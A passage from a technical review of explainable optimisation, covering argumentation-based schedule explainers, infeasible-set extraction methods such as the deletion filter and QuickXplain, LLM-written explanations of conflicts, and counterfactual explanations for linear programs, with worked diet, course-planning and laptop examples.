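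The gap is wider when, for example, one machine has two 50-minute jobs and the other has 51 one-minute jobs. The loads are 100 and 51 minutes, and swapping a long job for a short one only reverses them. This schedule also passes, although a makespan of 76 minutes is possible.

The single exchange condition does limit how bad an efficient schedule can be, and the reason takes only a few lines. Call the makespan C. If a critical machine has only one job, no schedule can be shorter. Otherwise its shortest job has length C/2 at most, so by the single exchange condition every other machine has a load of at least C/2. The total work is then at least

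C + (m − 1) × C/2 = C × (m + 1)/2

No schedule can finish before the average load, the total work divided by m, so C is at most 2m/(m + 1) = 2 − 2/(m + 1) times the best possible makespan. Rohwedder, Safari and Vredeveld (2024), in *A k-swap Local Search for Makespan Scheduling*, credit this bound to Finn and Horowitz and report that testing swaps as well does not improve it. The bound is 4/3 for two machines and about 1.9 for twenty, so a ward with twenty nurses could in principle have an "efficient" schedule that takes nearly twice as long as necessary.

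Čyras and colleagues know that their conditions are necessary for optimality but not sufficient, and they accept this because makespan scheduling is NP-hard. They argue that, as a result, no method can check and explain the optimality of an arbitrary schedule in *polynomial time* (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP. That would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. Feasibility is easier to check because the program only has to examine the schedule itself, whereas proving optimality requires showing that no other schedule is better.

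The hardness result concerns the worst case, and with little extra computation a tool could show its users more than "efficient". In the first example the total work is 18, so no schedule for two machines can finish before 9. Printing that bound beside the makespan of 10 would show the planner that a better schedule might save an hour. A tool could also test larger exchanges, using an algorithm by Rohwedder and colleagues that searches for improving exchanges of up to k jobs between two machines. For k = 3 the search takes about n² steps per pair of machines, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of the n³ of the obvious method. It would find an improvement in both of the schedules above. It would still miss some suboptimal schedules, because if some fixed k were always enough, optimality would be quick to check after all.

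An optimal schedule can also fail the single exchange condition. Take three machines: the first has one job of length 10, the second has two jobs of length 5, and the third is idle. The schedule is optimal because no schedule can have a makespan below 10. But the second machine is also critical, and its load exceeds the third's by 10, which is more than the length of either of its jobs. The schedule therefore fails the condition, and the manager reads that moving a job of length 5 would improve it. If the template describes the improvement as a shorter longest shift, as in the nurse example, this explanation is false, because the first machine still needs 10.

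The paper's claim that every optimal schedule meets both conditions is therefore wrong when there are three or more machines and some tie for busiest. The proof covers only the two machines involved in the exchange. The advice is still reasonable, because one fewer nurse would have to stay to the end. Rohwedder and colleagues explicitly count such a change as an improvement. A template that said "fewer nurses would finish last" would be accurate.

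### A tool for nurse rostering

Čyras, Karamlou and colleagues (2020) turned the method into software in *AI-assisted Schedule Explainer for Nurse Rostering*. The public code, *ArgOpt*, began as a master's project. The user enters the jobs, their lengths and any fixed decisions, then either enters a schedule or has the free solver GLPK find one. The tool draws the schedule as a chart, lists what is wrong with it, and offers actions such as moving a job. It checks the schedule again after each action, so the user avoids making two repairs that cancel each other out.

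The order of the explanations matters when a schedule has many faults. The tool first reports problems with feasibility and fixed decisions, then lists moves and swaps in order of the time they would save. A separate interface for nurse rostering shows nurses and procedures as cards. It displays only the most relevant explanation at a time and can read it aloud. It also gives each nurse a face whose expression depends on the schedule.

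On a modest virtual machine, the tool produced its explanations in well under a second when the number of nurses times the number of jobs was 1,000 or less, for example 20 nurses and 50 jobs. The developers ran more than thirty surveys, whose respondents ranged from school leavers to people with extensive knowledge of optimisation. Most found the tool usable and its explanations understandable, but the results were not statistically significant. The operational manager of an urgent care centre also liked the tool, but the evaluation did not measure whether people could use it to find mistakes.

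The developers describe the nurse interface as an illustration, not something a ward could use. The objective is a larger obstacle to real use. Makespan scheduling aims to get the last nurse home as early as possible, but a real roster has to cover shifts around the clock and respect contracts, rest periods and holidays. The 2018 paper lists contractual obligations as an extension for later work. Until someone adds such rules, a schedule that gives a nurse too little rest can pass all three tests. A nurse would probably see the problem at once from the schedule, as the Boston parents did with their school times, but the tool's explanations would not point to it.

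### Travel, job order, skills and instruments

Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) present the most developed version so far in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*. They built it with Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities, and tried it on 28 of the company's employees. Its users send operators to jobs at different places and have to revise the plan when someone calls in sick or an instrument breaks. The length of a job may depend on who does it, and the order of the jobs determines how far each operator travels.

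An operator's cost is a weighted sum, α × working time + β × distance travelled, and the aim is to keep the highest cost as low as possible. The single exchange condition now has to include the detour. If operator i′ goes from job a to job b, and the planner inserts job j between them, the extra distance is

d(a, j) + d(j, b) − d(a, b)

where d is the distance between two places. For a busiest operator i, the condition becomes

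C_i − C_i′ ≤ α × (time i′ needs for j) + β × (extra distance)

A longer formula does the same for swaps. As before, the program deletes an attack where a move would improve the schedule and adds an attack where a swap would improve it.

Another framework examines each operator's own route. Suppose an operator starts and ends at (0, 0), with job A at (3, 4) and jobs B and C both at (5, 12). In the order B, A, C, she travels 13 + 8.25 + 8.25 + 13 = 42.5. If she does A first, she travels 5 + 8.25 + 0 + 13 = 26.2. The argument that she does job A therefore attacks itself in the original order, and the planner learns that moving A would shorten the route. The program uses this graph only to look for better orders. Other parts of the program check that the sequence is valid, with one job in each position.

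Skills and instruments need less new theory. An operator who lacks a skill that a job requires has, in effect, a fixed decision against that job, so the argument for assigning them the job attacks itself. Like jobs, instruments each go to exactly one operator and may require a skill, such as a driving licence for a van. An additional framework checks that the operator assigned to a job also has the instruments it requires.

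Leigh and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5, so the model adds half the working time to half the distance, and the result depends on the units. If someone switches from kilometres to miles without changing the weights, travel counts for less and a different set of schedules passes the tests. No attack in any of the frameworks concerns the weights, so a planner would have to notice the effect of the units herself.

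The other feature is a mistake in the problem statement. As printed, an operator may do a job only if every instrument she can use is among those the job requires, so an operator who can use no instruments could do any job. The inclusion should be reversed, so that she must be able to use every instrument the job requires. The paper's rule for skills has the inclusion in the correct direction. If a programmer copied the printed rule for instruments, the resulting explanations would accurately reflect the wrong rule.

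### What the graph adds to a list of faults

The manager reads sentences and never has to look at a graph, so the program may not need one. To build the optimality framework, the program first tests every possible move and swap against an inequality. Each failed inequality changes one attack, and each changed attack produces one sentence, so a program that printed the failed inequalities directly would produce the same sentences. It would not be slow, because 20 nurses and 50 jobs give at most 950 moves and 1,225 swaps.

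In reply, Čyras and colleagues argue that an argumentation framework gives the explanation a formal basis. A single test, whether a set is stable, covers feasibility, efficiency and fixed decisions, and a set that passes is a certificate that anyone can check. They also point out that other argument-based explanations often require the user to follow a long chain of attacks, while theirs never involve more than two assignments. *Argumentative XAI*, a survey (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), adds that argumentation has well-developed theory and algorithms and can represent very different systems, from film recommenders to neural networks. It also cites work in the social sciences that treats explaining as a form of arguing.

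The reuse of the theory is the most convincing of these points, and the workforce version supports it. Leigh and colleagues reused the feasibility framework for instruments and the fixed decision framework for skills almost unchanged. They had to derive new inequalities for travel, but a plain list of conditions would have needed those too. The certificate is a weaker argument, because a list with a tick beside each condition is also easy to check. Nobody appears to have compared the two with users. The trial at Terranova compared the tool with working by hand, so any benefit could have come from the automatic checks alone.

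The graph can even make some improvements harder to represent. An attack connects two arguments, which suits moves and swaps. But the exchange that improves the schedule with makespan 10 involves three assignments, because it trades one long job for two short ones. This exchange would be one more line in a list, but it doesn't fit naturally into Dung's framework without extra arguments or a richer kind of attack.

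A graph is more useful when the reasons depend on each other. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) describes a method for answering users who ask why their preferred solution would be worse. It produces a "graph of reasons" in plain language, meant to show how one reason leads to another. The graph uses the connections between nodes, whereas the scheduling method limits each explanation to a single attack. However, the graph is not an argumentation framework, and the paper reports results on computing time, not on whether readers follow the connections. In the related field of automated planning, *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) turns the explanation of a whole plan into an argument that is acceptable only if the plan is valid.

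Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, is stricter about all such layers. He derives explanations of a satellite schedule from the optimisation model itself, for instance as a minimal set of constraints that rule a request out. An argumentation framework may rephrase or reorder these explanations but must not add claims. He worries that a layer built separately from the solver may cite a cause that did not matter, omit some of the causes that matter together, or change its explanation when the solver runs again with a different random seed. In his experiment, a baseline that explained the schedule afterwards cited wrong causes in 29% of cases.

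The makespan method mostly meets this standard because its attacks come from the model's inequalities. It falls short in two of the cases above. When machines tie for busiest, the sentence describes an improvement that the model does not support. When the manager has fixed some decisions, the advice to move job 1 omits the rule that forbids the move, which is close to Khan's worry about incomplete causes.

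### Weighted arguments for a satellite

*Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation* (Powell and Riccardi, 2024) applies argumentation to a satellite that photographs places on Earth, analyses the images and sends them to a ground station. A program trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, chooses each action. Arguments can support an action as well as attack it, and each has a numerical weight. An action's score is the sum of its arguments' weights. If the chosen action scores highest, Powell and Riccardi conclude that the decision was justified.

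One of their examples compares sending down the image of target 4, which the program chose, with sending down that of target 7. Rounded, the weights are:

| | Target 4 (chosen) | Target 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough power | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Image still wanted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Analysed image in memory | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ground station in reach | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability the program gave this action | 0.97 | 0.03 |
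| Attacks from other actions | −0.69 | −1.63 |
| Total | 4.01 | 2.12 |

The physical conditions are identical for both targets, and the attacks from other actions also come from the program's probabilities, so the whole difference between 4.01 and 2.12 reflects the program's preference. An operator learns that both actions were possible and that the program strongly favoured one, but not why. If the program favoured target 4 for a bad reason, the score would be just as high. In the makespan method, however, the test does not depend on the solver's preferences, so a poor schedule can fail it.

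The approach also needs a lot of computation, with more than 3,500 calculations for each time step. The full schedule has 9,000 actions, and Powell and Riccardi work through three of them as a sample. A doctoral thesis at the same university, *Explainable AI in satellite scheduling* (2026), combines argumentation with knowledge graphs and large language models.

Another of the three examples contains an error. The program photographs target 7, and the paper gives a photograph of target 10 as the next best alternative, with a score of 1.49, although target 10 was out of view at the time. Under the method, an invisible target should count as −5, so that no amount of support can outweigh it, but the worked figures use −1. With −5, the score would have been about −2.5. Readers can find this error only because the paper prints every weight, and an operator who saw only the totals would mistake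 an impossible photograph for a reasonable second choice.

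## Finding the constraints that rule out a requested solution

The argumentation tools for scheduling need a complete schedule to check, but most people request only part of a solution. For example, a supplier wants an order, or a student wants one course moved, and neither knows what the rest of the solution should look like. A solver can complete the solution around the request or, if no solution includes it, isolate a small group of constraints that rule it out.

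### Turning a question into a conflict

An irreducible infeasible set is a group of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, but can be if any one of them is dropped. Modellers mainly use these sets for debugging. When a model unexpectedly has no solution, they want to know whether the data contain an error, the formulation is wrong, or the problem itself is impossible, according to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a release of an open-source solver.

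To answer "why can I not have this?", an analyst makes the model infeasible on purpose:

1. Add the request as a constraint and solve again.
2. If no solution exists, extract an irreducible infeasible set. It contains the request and the constraints that rule it out.
3. If a solution exists but costs more than the present optimum, add a second constraint that forbids any extra cost. The model is now infeasible, and the analyst can extract a set as before.
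4. If a solution exists at the same cost, there is no conflict, and the model gives no reason to refuse.

In the diet problem, supplier 2 wanted to sell at least 100 g of beans and 250 g of rice. The buyer could meet her request for 9,686.5, so the analyst adds a cost limit of 5,250, the present optimum. These three constraints then form an irreducible infeasible set:

- at least 100 g of beans from supplier 2
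- at least 35 g of fat
- a cost of at most 5,250.

The reduced costs show why the three constraints can't all hold together, although any two of them can. Including 100 g of her beans in a ration with enough fat raises the cost by at least 1,284, to at least 6,534.

There are two more such sets. The first contains the rice request and the same two limits, which conflict because a ration with the rice and enough fat costs at least 8,402.5. The second contains both requests, the cost limit and the energy requirement. Her beans and rice cost 4,774 and supply 1,235 kcal. The cheapest way to reach 2,100 kcal is to add wheat for 786, which brings the total cost to 5,560.

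The cost limit should be added only in step 3. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, include it from the start. If it appears in the set, they conclude that the request is possible but leads to a worse solution, which can be wrong. Suppose supplier 2 asks to sell 15 kg of beans. No budget would be large enough, because the model caps each purchase at 10 kg. But 15 kg of her beans also cost 215,100, so the request conflicts with the cost limit alone, and the solver may return just the request and that limit. She would then wrongly believe that a buyer with a larger budget could place the order.

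### The deletion filter

The simplest way to extract a set of conflicting constraints is the *deletion filter*, which Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991. It drops each constraint in turn and puts it back only if the remaining constraints can all hold together.

For supplier 2's request there are six constraints to test. The limits on single purchases stay in the model throughout.

| Constraint dropped | Lowest cost under the others | Result |
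|---|---|---|
| Energy | 9,686.5 | Still above 5,250, so it stays out |
| Protein | 9,686.5 | Still above 5,250, so it stays out |
| Fat | 4,774 | Within the limit, so it goes back in |
| Beans | 8,402.5 | Still above 5,250, so it stays out |
| Rice | 5,250 | Within the limit, so it goes back in |
| Cost limit | No limit to meet | Feasible, so it goes back in |

The filter returns rice, fat and the cost limit. One pass is enough because the filter puts a constraint back only if the others can all be satisfied without it, and they still can be after the filter removes more of them.

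The order of the tests determines which conflict the filter returns. It returns the conflict over beans if it tests rice before beans, and the conflict over energy if it tests fat first.

The test of the rice request passes with no slack because the cost limit equals the optimum. If an analyst enters the optimum rounded down, the nutrient requirements and the cost limit conflict even without the request, and the resulting set of conflicting constraints might not include the request. Raising the limit slightly avoids this.

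### QuickXplain

Testing constraints one at a time takes thousands of feasibility tests in a model with thousands of constraints, and in an integer program each test can be a hard problem. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) speeds up the search by testing many constraints at once. The method splits the list of constraints in half and discards the back half if the front half is infeasible by itself. Otherwise, it keeps the front half in place while it searches the back half for members of the conflict, and then searches the front half in the same way.

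With the six constraints in the order of the table, the front half holds the three nutrient requirements. The decisive tests are these:

- The nutrient requirements can hold together, so the back half contains part of the conflict.
- They can also hold with both requests, so the cost limit is part of it.
- They cannot hold with the beans and the cost limit, so the rice request is unnecessary.
- They can hold with the cost limit alone, so the beans are part of it.
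- The beans and the cost limit can hold with energy and protein, so fat is part of it.
- The beans, the cost limit and fat cannot all hold, so energy and protein are unnecessary.

Given the same list, QuickXplain returns the conflict over beans, and the deletion filter returns the one over rice. QuickXplain favours constraints near the front of the list. Junker intended this, so that users could put the constraints they care about most first and the explanation would tend to contain them.

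On a list this short, QuickXplain needs more tests than the deletion filter, eleven rather than seven if both counts include the initial check that the constraints conflict. On longer lists it can need fewer. To find a conflict of k constraints among n, QuickXplain needs at most about 2k × log₂(n/k) + 2k tests. For three constraints among 768, that is at most about 54 tests, while the deletion filter needs 768.

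*Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) gives what Rodler describes as the first proof that the algorithm is correct as Junker formulated it. Junker's paper had appeared sixteen years earlier and had 420 citations by then. Rodler writes that even very able professors could not see why the method works until they had gone through an example line by line.

### One refusal, several conflicts

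Each of the three sets in the diet problem is a correct but incomplete reason for the refusal. If the buyer hears only about rice, fat and cost, he may think that dropping the fat requirement would let him accept the order, but the energy requirement would still prevent it.

To make a request possible, someone has to break every conflict. Lifting the cost limit alone does this. If the limit stays, the buyer can drop both the fat and energy requirements, or she can drop only the fat requirement if supplier 2 gives up either the beans or the rice. To tell her which changes would help, an analyst therefore needs all the conflicts, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

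Solvers usually return one set of conflicting constraints and do not guarantee that it is the smallest. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti, 2026) presents a method for finding the smallest, a problem that is NP-hard even for linear programs. The method found a set and proved it the smallest for about half of thirty test models, each with at most 1,000 removable elements. The gain for the reader may be modest. In tests by Lera-Leri and colleagues, which Fischetti cites, the smallest set took about 10,000 times as long to find as the set from the commercial solver CPLEX, and was more than two constraints shorter in only 7% of cases.

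The size also depends on what counts as a constraint. Fischetti includes the limits on single variables and the requirement that some be whole numbers. By that count, the conflict over beans grows from three members to seven, because the proof also relies on the buyer not purchasing negative amounts of four other items, which is of no use to Supplier 2. But leaving out such limits can hide something important, such as the artificial cap of 10 kg that prevents the sale of 15 kg of beans. SCIP has an option that leaves all such limits in place and removes only the other constraints, so the cap would not appear in its explanation.

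Rounding can make constraints appear to conflict when they do not. In one of Fischetti's test models, the official checking program accepted a set of constraints as infeasible, although exact arithmetic showed that they could all hold together. Time limits carry a similar risk, because a solver that runs out of time before finding a solution has not proved that none exists. Fischetti's program stops when it cannot settle a test, so an unsettled test never affects the bounds it reports.

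### Which mistakes a conflict exposes

If someone knows that the requested solution works in practice, at least one of the other constraints in the set must be wrong, so the set helps them find the error. Suppose the farmer's maize contains 10% protein, but he enters 7%. The model now recommends 2.73 kg of soya meal. He has fed his cattle 8 kg of maize and 2 kg of soya meal for years with good results, so he asks why the model rules out that mix. The mix conflicts with the protein requirement, because the model calculates that it contains 1.36 kg of protein and the requirement is 1.6 kg. He therefore only has to check the protein figures and the requirement.

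The method fails when an error makes the model allow a mix that it should rule out, as with the damp maize. Suppose the farmer suspects this and asks for 2.73 kg of soya meal. The model allows this at a higher cost, so the analyst adds the €2.60 cost limit. The only irreducible infeasible set then contains the request, the cost limit and the requirement for 10 kg of feed. It does not include the protein requirement, even though the protein figure is the mistake.

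Nor can a conflict include a constraint that nobody wrote down, such as the working hours of Boston's parents.

### Loosening a constraint instead of dropping it

Supplier 2 cannot tell from a conflict how far a limit would have to move. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to combine these tools with a language model, mentions a common repair for linear programs, which lets every constraint fall short by some amount and minimises the total shortfall, with a penalty for each unit.

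The penalties largely determine the result. Suppose the buyer must accept supplier 2's order, and a gram of fat, a kilocalorie and a unit of money all carry the same penalty. The repair with the lowest total penalty raises the cost by about 310 and cuts the fat in the ration from 35 g to 7.5 g. Nobody would choose that ration on purpose, but it has the lowest penalty because replacing a gram of fat costs 150 units of money, while leaving it out is penalised only as much as spending one. If the buyer refuses to pay anything more, the ration falls to 5.4 g of fat and 1,759 kcal.

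Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, loosen constraints in stages. Their example is a shop with five laptops:

| Brand | Screen (inches) | Memory (MB) | Battery (hours) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 15.4 | 1,024 | 2.2 | $1,499.99 |
| Sony | 11.1 | 1,024 | 11.0 | $2,349.99 |
| Lenovo | 15.0 | 512 | 10.0 | $2,616.99 |
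| HP | 15.0 | 512 | 4.5 | $785.99 |
| Lenovo | 14.0 | 512 | 4.5 | $1,899.00 |

A customer wants a Lenovo with a screen of at least 15 inches, 512 MB of memory and a battery that lasts 10 hours. Only the third laptop qualifies, and she then asks for one that costs at most $2,000. The algorithm fixes the price limit, drops all her other requirements, and tightens them again one at a time. It can restore the brand, screen size and memory requirements in full, but it can raise the battery requirement only to 2.2 hours, not to 4.5. The shop therefore tells her that she can have a laptop for at most $2,000 if she accepts 2.2 hours of battery life instead of 10.

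The algorithm makes the whole compromise on the last requirement in the list. If it restored battery life before screen size, it would arrive at the $1,899 Lenovo with a 14-inch screen and 4.5 hours of battery life. Gupta and colleagues concede that this laptop is arguably closer to the original one, and they call their findings preliminary. The customer should decide whether she prefers one large compromise or two small ones, so a shop should show her both laptops.

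The size of the change can also help an analyst look for errors. If a request fails by 1% of a figure that is only a rough estimate, the figure needs checking.

### Explaining a conflict one step at a time

A long conflict is hard to follow even if every constraint in it is clear. The main example in Lera-Leri and colleagues is a six-semester computing degree at Western Sydney University that starts in autumn. The optimal plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and a student asks why it is not in semester 4. The conflict they print contains the request and eight rules:

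- A student can take Programming Fundamentals only once.
- Programming Techniques is not available in autumn.
- Object Oriented Programming is not available in autumn.
- Operating Systems Programming is not available in spring.
- Programming Fundamentals comes before Programming Techniques.
- Programming Fundamentals comes before Object Oriented Programming.
- Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming comes before Operating Systems Programming.
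- Operating Systems Programming is compulsory.

*Step-wise explanations* put such rules in order. Each step combines a few constraints with facts from earlier steps and derives one simple new fact. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, developed the method on logic puzzles. Their hardest came from someone who had got stuck and wondered whether the puzzle itself contained a mistake. Later work extended the method to problems without a solution. For the degree plan, the steps could be:

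1. Programming Fundamentals is in semester 4 and nowhere else, so Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming cannot come before semester 5.
2. Operating Systems Programming has to follow one of them, so it cannot come before semester 6.
3. Semester 6 is in spring, when Operating Systems Programming is not available.
4. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, so the request is impossible.

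These steps don't use the two rules about autumn, so the printed conflict is not irreducible as a list of sentences. This is probably because the model has a separate precedence constraint for every semester, while each sentence covers many such constraints. A set of constraints can be irreducible for the solver even if its printed version includes sentences the reader does not need.

Some solvers can output a proof that a problem has no solution, which another program can check. The proof is too technical for most users, but it contains a chain of reasoning that Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) turn into an explanation in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*. They delete the steps about variables that the software added, replace the solver's constraints with the ones the user wrote, and remove redundant reasons. This produces explanations up to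 100 times faster than building them step by step, with little effect on their length.

A fact can have several explanations. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) shows two steps that both prove that the same Sudoku cell contains a 6, so a program has to choose between them. Step-wise explanation suits puzzles and timetables, where each step rules out particular values. It is less useful for the diet problem, where the conflict comes from adding up costs and one line of arithmetic explains it better.

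### Putting the conflict into words

Lera-Leri and colleagues use a language model only for the last of their five stages, which is to write the explanation. Before that, they match the question to a template, and the template determines the constraint to add:

| Question | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Why is subject u not planned in semester l? | u is in semester l |
| Why is subject u planned? | u is in no semester |
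| Why is subject u planned instead of subject v? | v is in some semester and u is in none |
| Why is this group of subjects planned in semester l? | At least one of the group is not in semester l |

The solver then computes an irreducible infeasible set, and a program turns each constraint in it into a fixed sentence, much as the scheduling tool does with attacks. The program also links any two constraints that share a decision variable, which produces the "graph of reasons" that the same group introduced in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*. The graph is always connected. If it split into two parts with no variable in common, each part could be satisfied by itself, so both could be satisfied together and the set would not be infeasible. The links have no direction, so they show which constraints are related but not the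 order in which to reason through them. The language model, GPT-4o, receives the sentences and links along with the question, the optimal plan and a description of the problem.

One test shows why the method does not leave the reasoning to the language model. Given only the data and the optimal plan, GPT-4o was asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3. It replied that the move would violate the prerequisites of other subjects. In fact, a plan with the subject in semester 3 is just as good. The full method reports this to the student, because the solver finds no conflict.

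The main evaluation compared explanations GPT-4o wrote from the graph with those it wrote from the same sentences without the links. It covered 130 questions about degree plans and project schedules. Completeness is the share of the conflict's constraints that an explanation mentions.

| | Degree plans: graph | Degree plans: list | Projects: graph | Projects: list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
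| Words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| Years of schooling needed to read it | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The links help mainly with conflicts of five or more constraints. With fewer, GPT-4o mentioned every constraint with or without the links. For the project schedules, finding the conflict took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds for solving the original problem.

But 84% is a weak result. If a text leaves out a necessary constraint, the ones it mentions can all hold together, so they do not explain the refusal. In the example about semester 4, the text written from the plain list mentions that the student can take Programming Fundamentals only once and that it must precede two other subjects, but leaves out Operating Systems Programming. A student could satisfy all three rules by taking Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 and the other two subjects in semester 6. Printing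 the fixed sentences would have been 100% complete, and the evaluation did not test whether readers prefer the prose. The readability scores give some reason to doubt that they do, because a text that requires almost 21 years of schooling is too difficult for most undergraduates.

A text that left out the two unnecessary rules about autumn would be better but would get a lower completeness score. The score also doesn't measure whether the statements are true. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan a study with students. They chose GPT-4o in March 2025, and current models may well omit less.

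### When the software misreads the question

A correct conflict doesn't help if it answers a different question from the one the user meant, and the templates allow this to happen. For example, a student who asks why four subjects are all in semester 2 may want to move all of them, but the constraint only requires one to move. The program could then report that an equally good plan exists, even though that plan leaves three of the four subjects in semester 2. The 5,900 test questions about degree plans came from the templates, so the tests did not measure how often software would misread a question in a student's own words.

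Other systems give the language model more freedom. OptiGuide, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2023, has the language model write code that changes the optimisation model, then runs the solver on the changed model and puts the result into words. This can handle questions that no template covers, but it also creates more opportunities for error, since the new code may alter a constraint that the user never mentioned. The solver would then return a correct solution to the wrong problem, with figures that look just as precise.

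The wording of an explanation may not reveal that the software added the wrong constraint. Suppose supplier 2 asks why the buyer takes none of her beans, and the software adds a constraint requiring at least 100 g of beans from either supplier. The conflict is again between the bean constraint, the fat requirement and the cost limit, so the explanation could match the correct one word for word, even though the lowest cost with the added constraint would be 5,900 instead of 6,534. If the software printed that constraint, "at least 100 g of beans from supplier 1 or supplier 2", she could see that it didn't match her question.

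## Counterfactual explanations for linear programs

A counterfactual explanation shows how much the numbers would have to change to get a different result, which a set of conflicting constraints does not. Wachter and colleagues proposed the idea in machine learning in 2017, for automated decisions such as loan approvals. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan if her salary had been €1,500 higher and her balance €900 higher. She can use this explanation without knowing how the bank's program works.

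In 2021 Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, applied the idea to optimisation. Their example is a patient who has to wait three months for an appointment. His medical urgency is 3 on the clinic's scale, and with a 5 he would have been seen next month. They kept the problem manageable with four restrictions:

- The request concerns a single decision variable, and only that variable's own number may change.
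- That number appears in the objective and in none of the constraints.
- The requested outcome is feasible.
- It does not already tie for best.

Restricting whose number may change also protects privacy, because the explanation reveals nothing about other patients. Kurtz and colleagues drop these restrictions for linear programs and let the data in the constraints change too.

### Three versions of the question

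Before anyone can compute a counterfactual explanation, four things have to be settled. For supplier 2 in the diet problem, they are:

- **The present problem.** Minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, where x holds the amounts of food, c the prices, A the nutrient contents and b the requirements.
- **The favoured solutions.** These are all rations with at least 100 g of beans and 250 g of rice from supplier 2.
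- **The mutable parameters.** She can change her own three prices, each to anything between zero and twice its present value.
- **The distance.** This measures the size of a change, here by adding up the absolute price changes.

Kurtz and colleagues then define three versions, which differ in what the new data guarantee:

- *Weak*: at least one optimal solution is favoured.
- *Strong*: every optimal solution is favoured.
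- *Relative*: some favoured solution is feasible and costs at most α times the present optimum, where α is a factor chosen in advance.

Every strong explanation is also weak, and a weak explanation is also strong if the new problem has only one optimal solution. A relative explanation does not require the favoured solution to be optimal, so the buyer might be able to find a cheaper one.

### What supplier 2 would have to charge

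With α = 1, the smallest price changes are these:

| | Relative | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price changes | Wheat from 500 to 29.1 | Beans from 1,434 to 150, rice from 1,336 to 75 | None exists |
| Ration the solver picks at the new prices | 1,750 g of supplier 2's wheat | 1,750 g of supplier 1's wheat | – |
| Cheapest ration that includes her request | 100 g of beans, 250 g of rice and 1,637.5 g of wheat, all hers | 100 g of beans and 6,800 g of rice, all hers | – |

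Each weak price is the food's fat content multiplied by the shadow price of fat, 150. At these prices, supplier 2's beans and rice and supplier 1's wheat all supply fat at the same cost, so the buyer has no reason to prefer any of them. The solver happened to pick the wheat again, so supplier 2 would have cut her prices by about 90% and still sold nothing.

The relative answer follows from the buyer's budget. The beans and rice cost 4,774 at her present prices, which leaves 476 of the original 5,250. The ration needs another 1,637.5 g of wheat to contain enough fat, so the wheat can cost at most 476 ÷ 16.375, or about 29.1 per 100 g.

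This is bad advice as a price list, because the buyer would take only her wheat, for about 509, a tenth of what supplier 1 was earning. It makes more sense as a package, in which she provides the whole ration, including beans and rice, for the 5,250 that the buyer pays now. But the buyer has to agree to the package, because a solver given only the prices will select just the cheap wheat.

Kurtz and colleagues report that their solver found no solution to the strong version in two hours. In fact, none exists. Each gram of fat comes with at least 165 kcal and 6 g of protein, whichever food supplies it. A ration with 35 g of fat therefore has at least 5,775 kcal and 210 g of protein, far more than it needs, so fat is the only requirement that matters. The buyer can always minimise the cost by getting all 35 g from the food that supplies fat most cheaply. That takes 1.75 kg of wheat, 3.5 kg of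 beans or 7 kg of rice, all within the 10 kg cap. So whatever supplier 2 charges, some optimal ration consists of a single food and does not include both beans and rice.

The proof depends on the limits in the model. If the cap on rice were 6 kg, free rice could supply only 30 g of fat, and very cheap beans would have to supply the rest. If prices could be negative, the buyer would take as much of both foods as the caps allow.

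### When nutrient contents can change too

Kurtz and colleagues also let supplier 2 change the nutrients in her food by up to 100%. The weak answer now cuts the price of the beans to 1,000 and of the rice to 8.8, doubles the protein in the beans and the fat in the rice, and removes 95% of the protein from the rice. Removing the protein works in the model because rice with its normal protein would meet the protein requirement by itself. With less protein in the rice, the buyer has a use for her beans, which now supply protein at 25 per gram, the same as supplier 1's wheat. Making rice less nutritious is odd advice for a supplier to the World Food Programme, and an analyst can prevent such answers by only allowing nutrient contents to rise.

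A strong explanation seems to exist in this setting, but the printed one does not quite work. It makes the beans free, sets their energy content and the rice's fat content to zero, and prices the rice at 327.3. At that price her rice costs the same per kcal as supplier 1's wheat, so the buyer could still do without the rice. A price of 327 would make the rice cheaper per kcal than the wheat.

The choice of distance also affects the explanation. Here a gram of fat counts the same as one unit of money, so doubling the fat in wheat is as small a change as reducing its price by 2. In the published version of the paper, Kurtz and colleagues measure changes as percentages instead.

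### The relation to inverse optimisation

Optimisation normally finds the best solution for given data, whereas *inverse optimisation* finds the smallest change in the data that would make a given solution optimal. In partial inverse optimisation, only some of the decisions are given, as exact values. Korikov and colleagues generalise both by letting users describe the result they want with a constraint, such as "some time next month". *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) likewise treats counterfactual explanations as a generalised form of inverse optimisation.

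This freedom makes the problem harder. If supplier 2 specified the entire ration and only prices could change, finding the smallest change would be a linear program, because the amounts would be known numbers. But she has no reason to care how much of supplier 1's wheat goes into the ration, and fixing that amount might rule out the smallest change.

### Why the weak version is hard to compute

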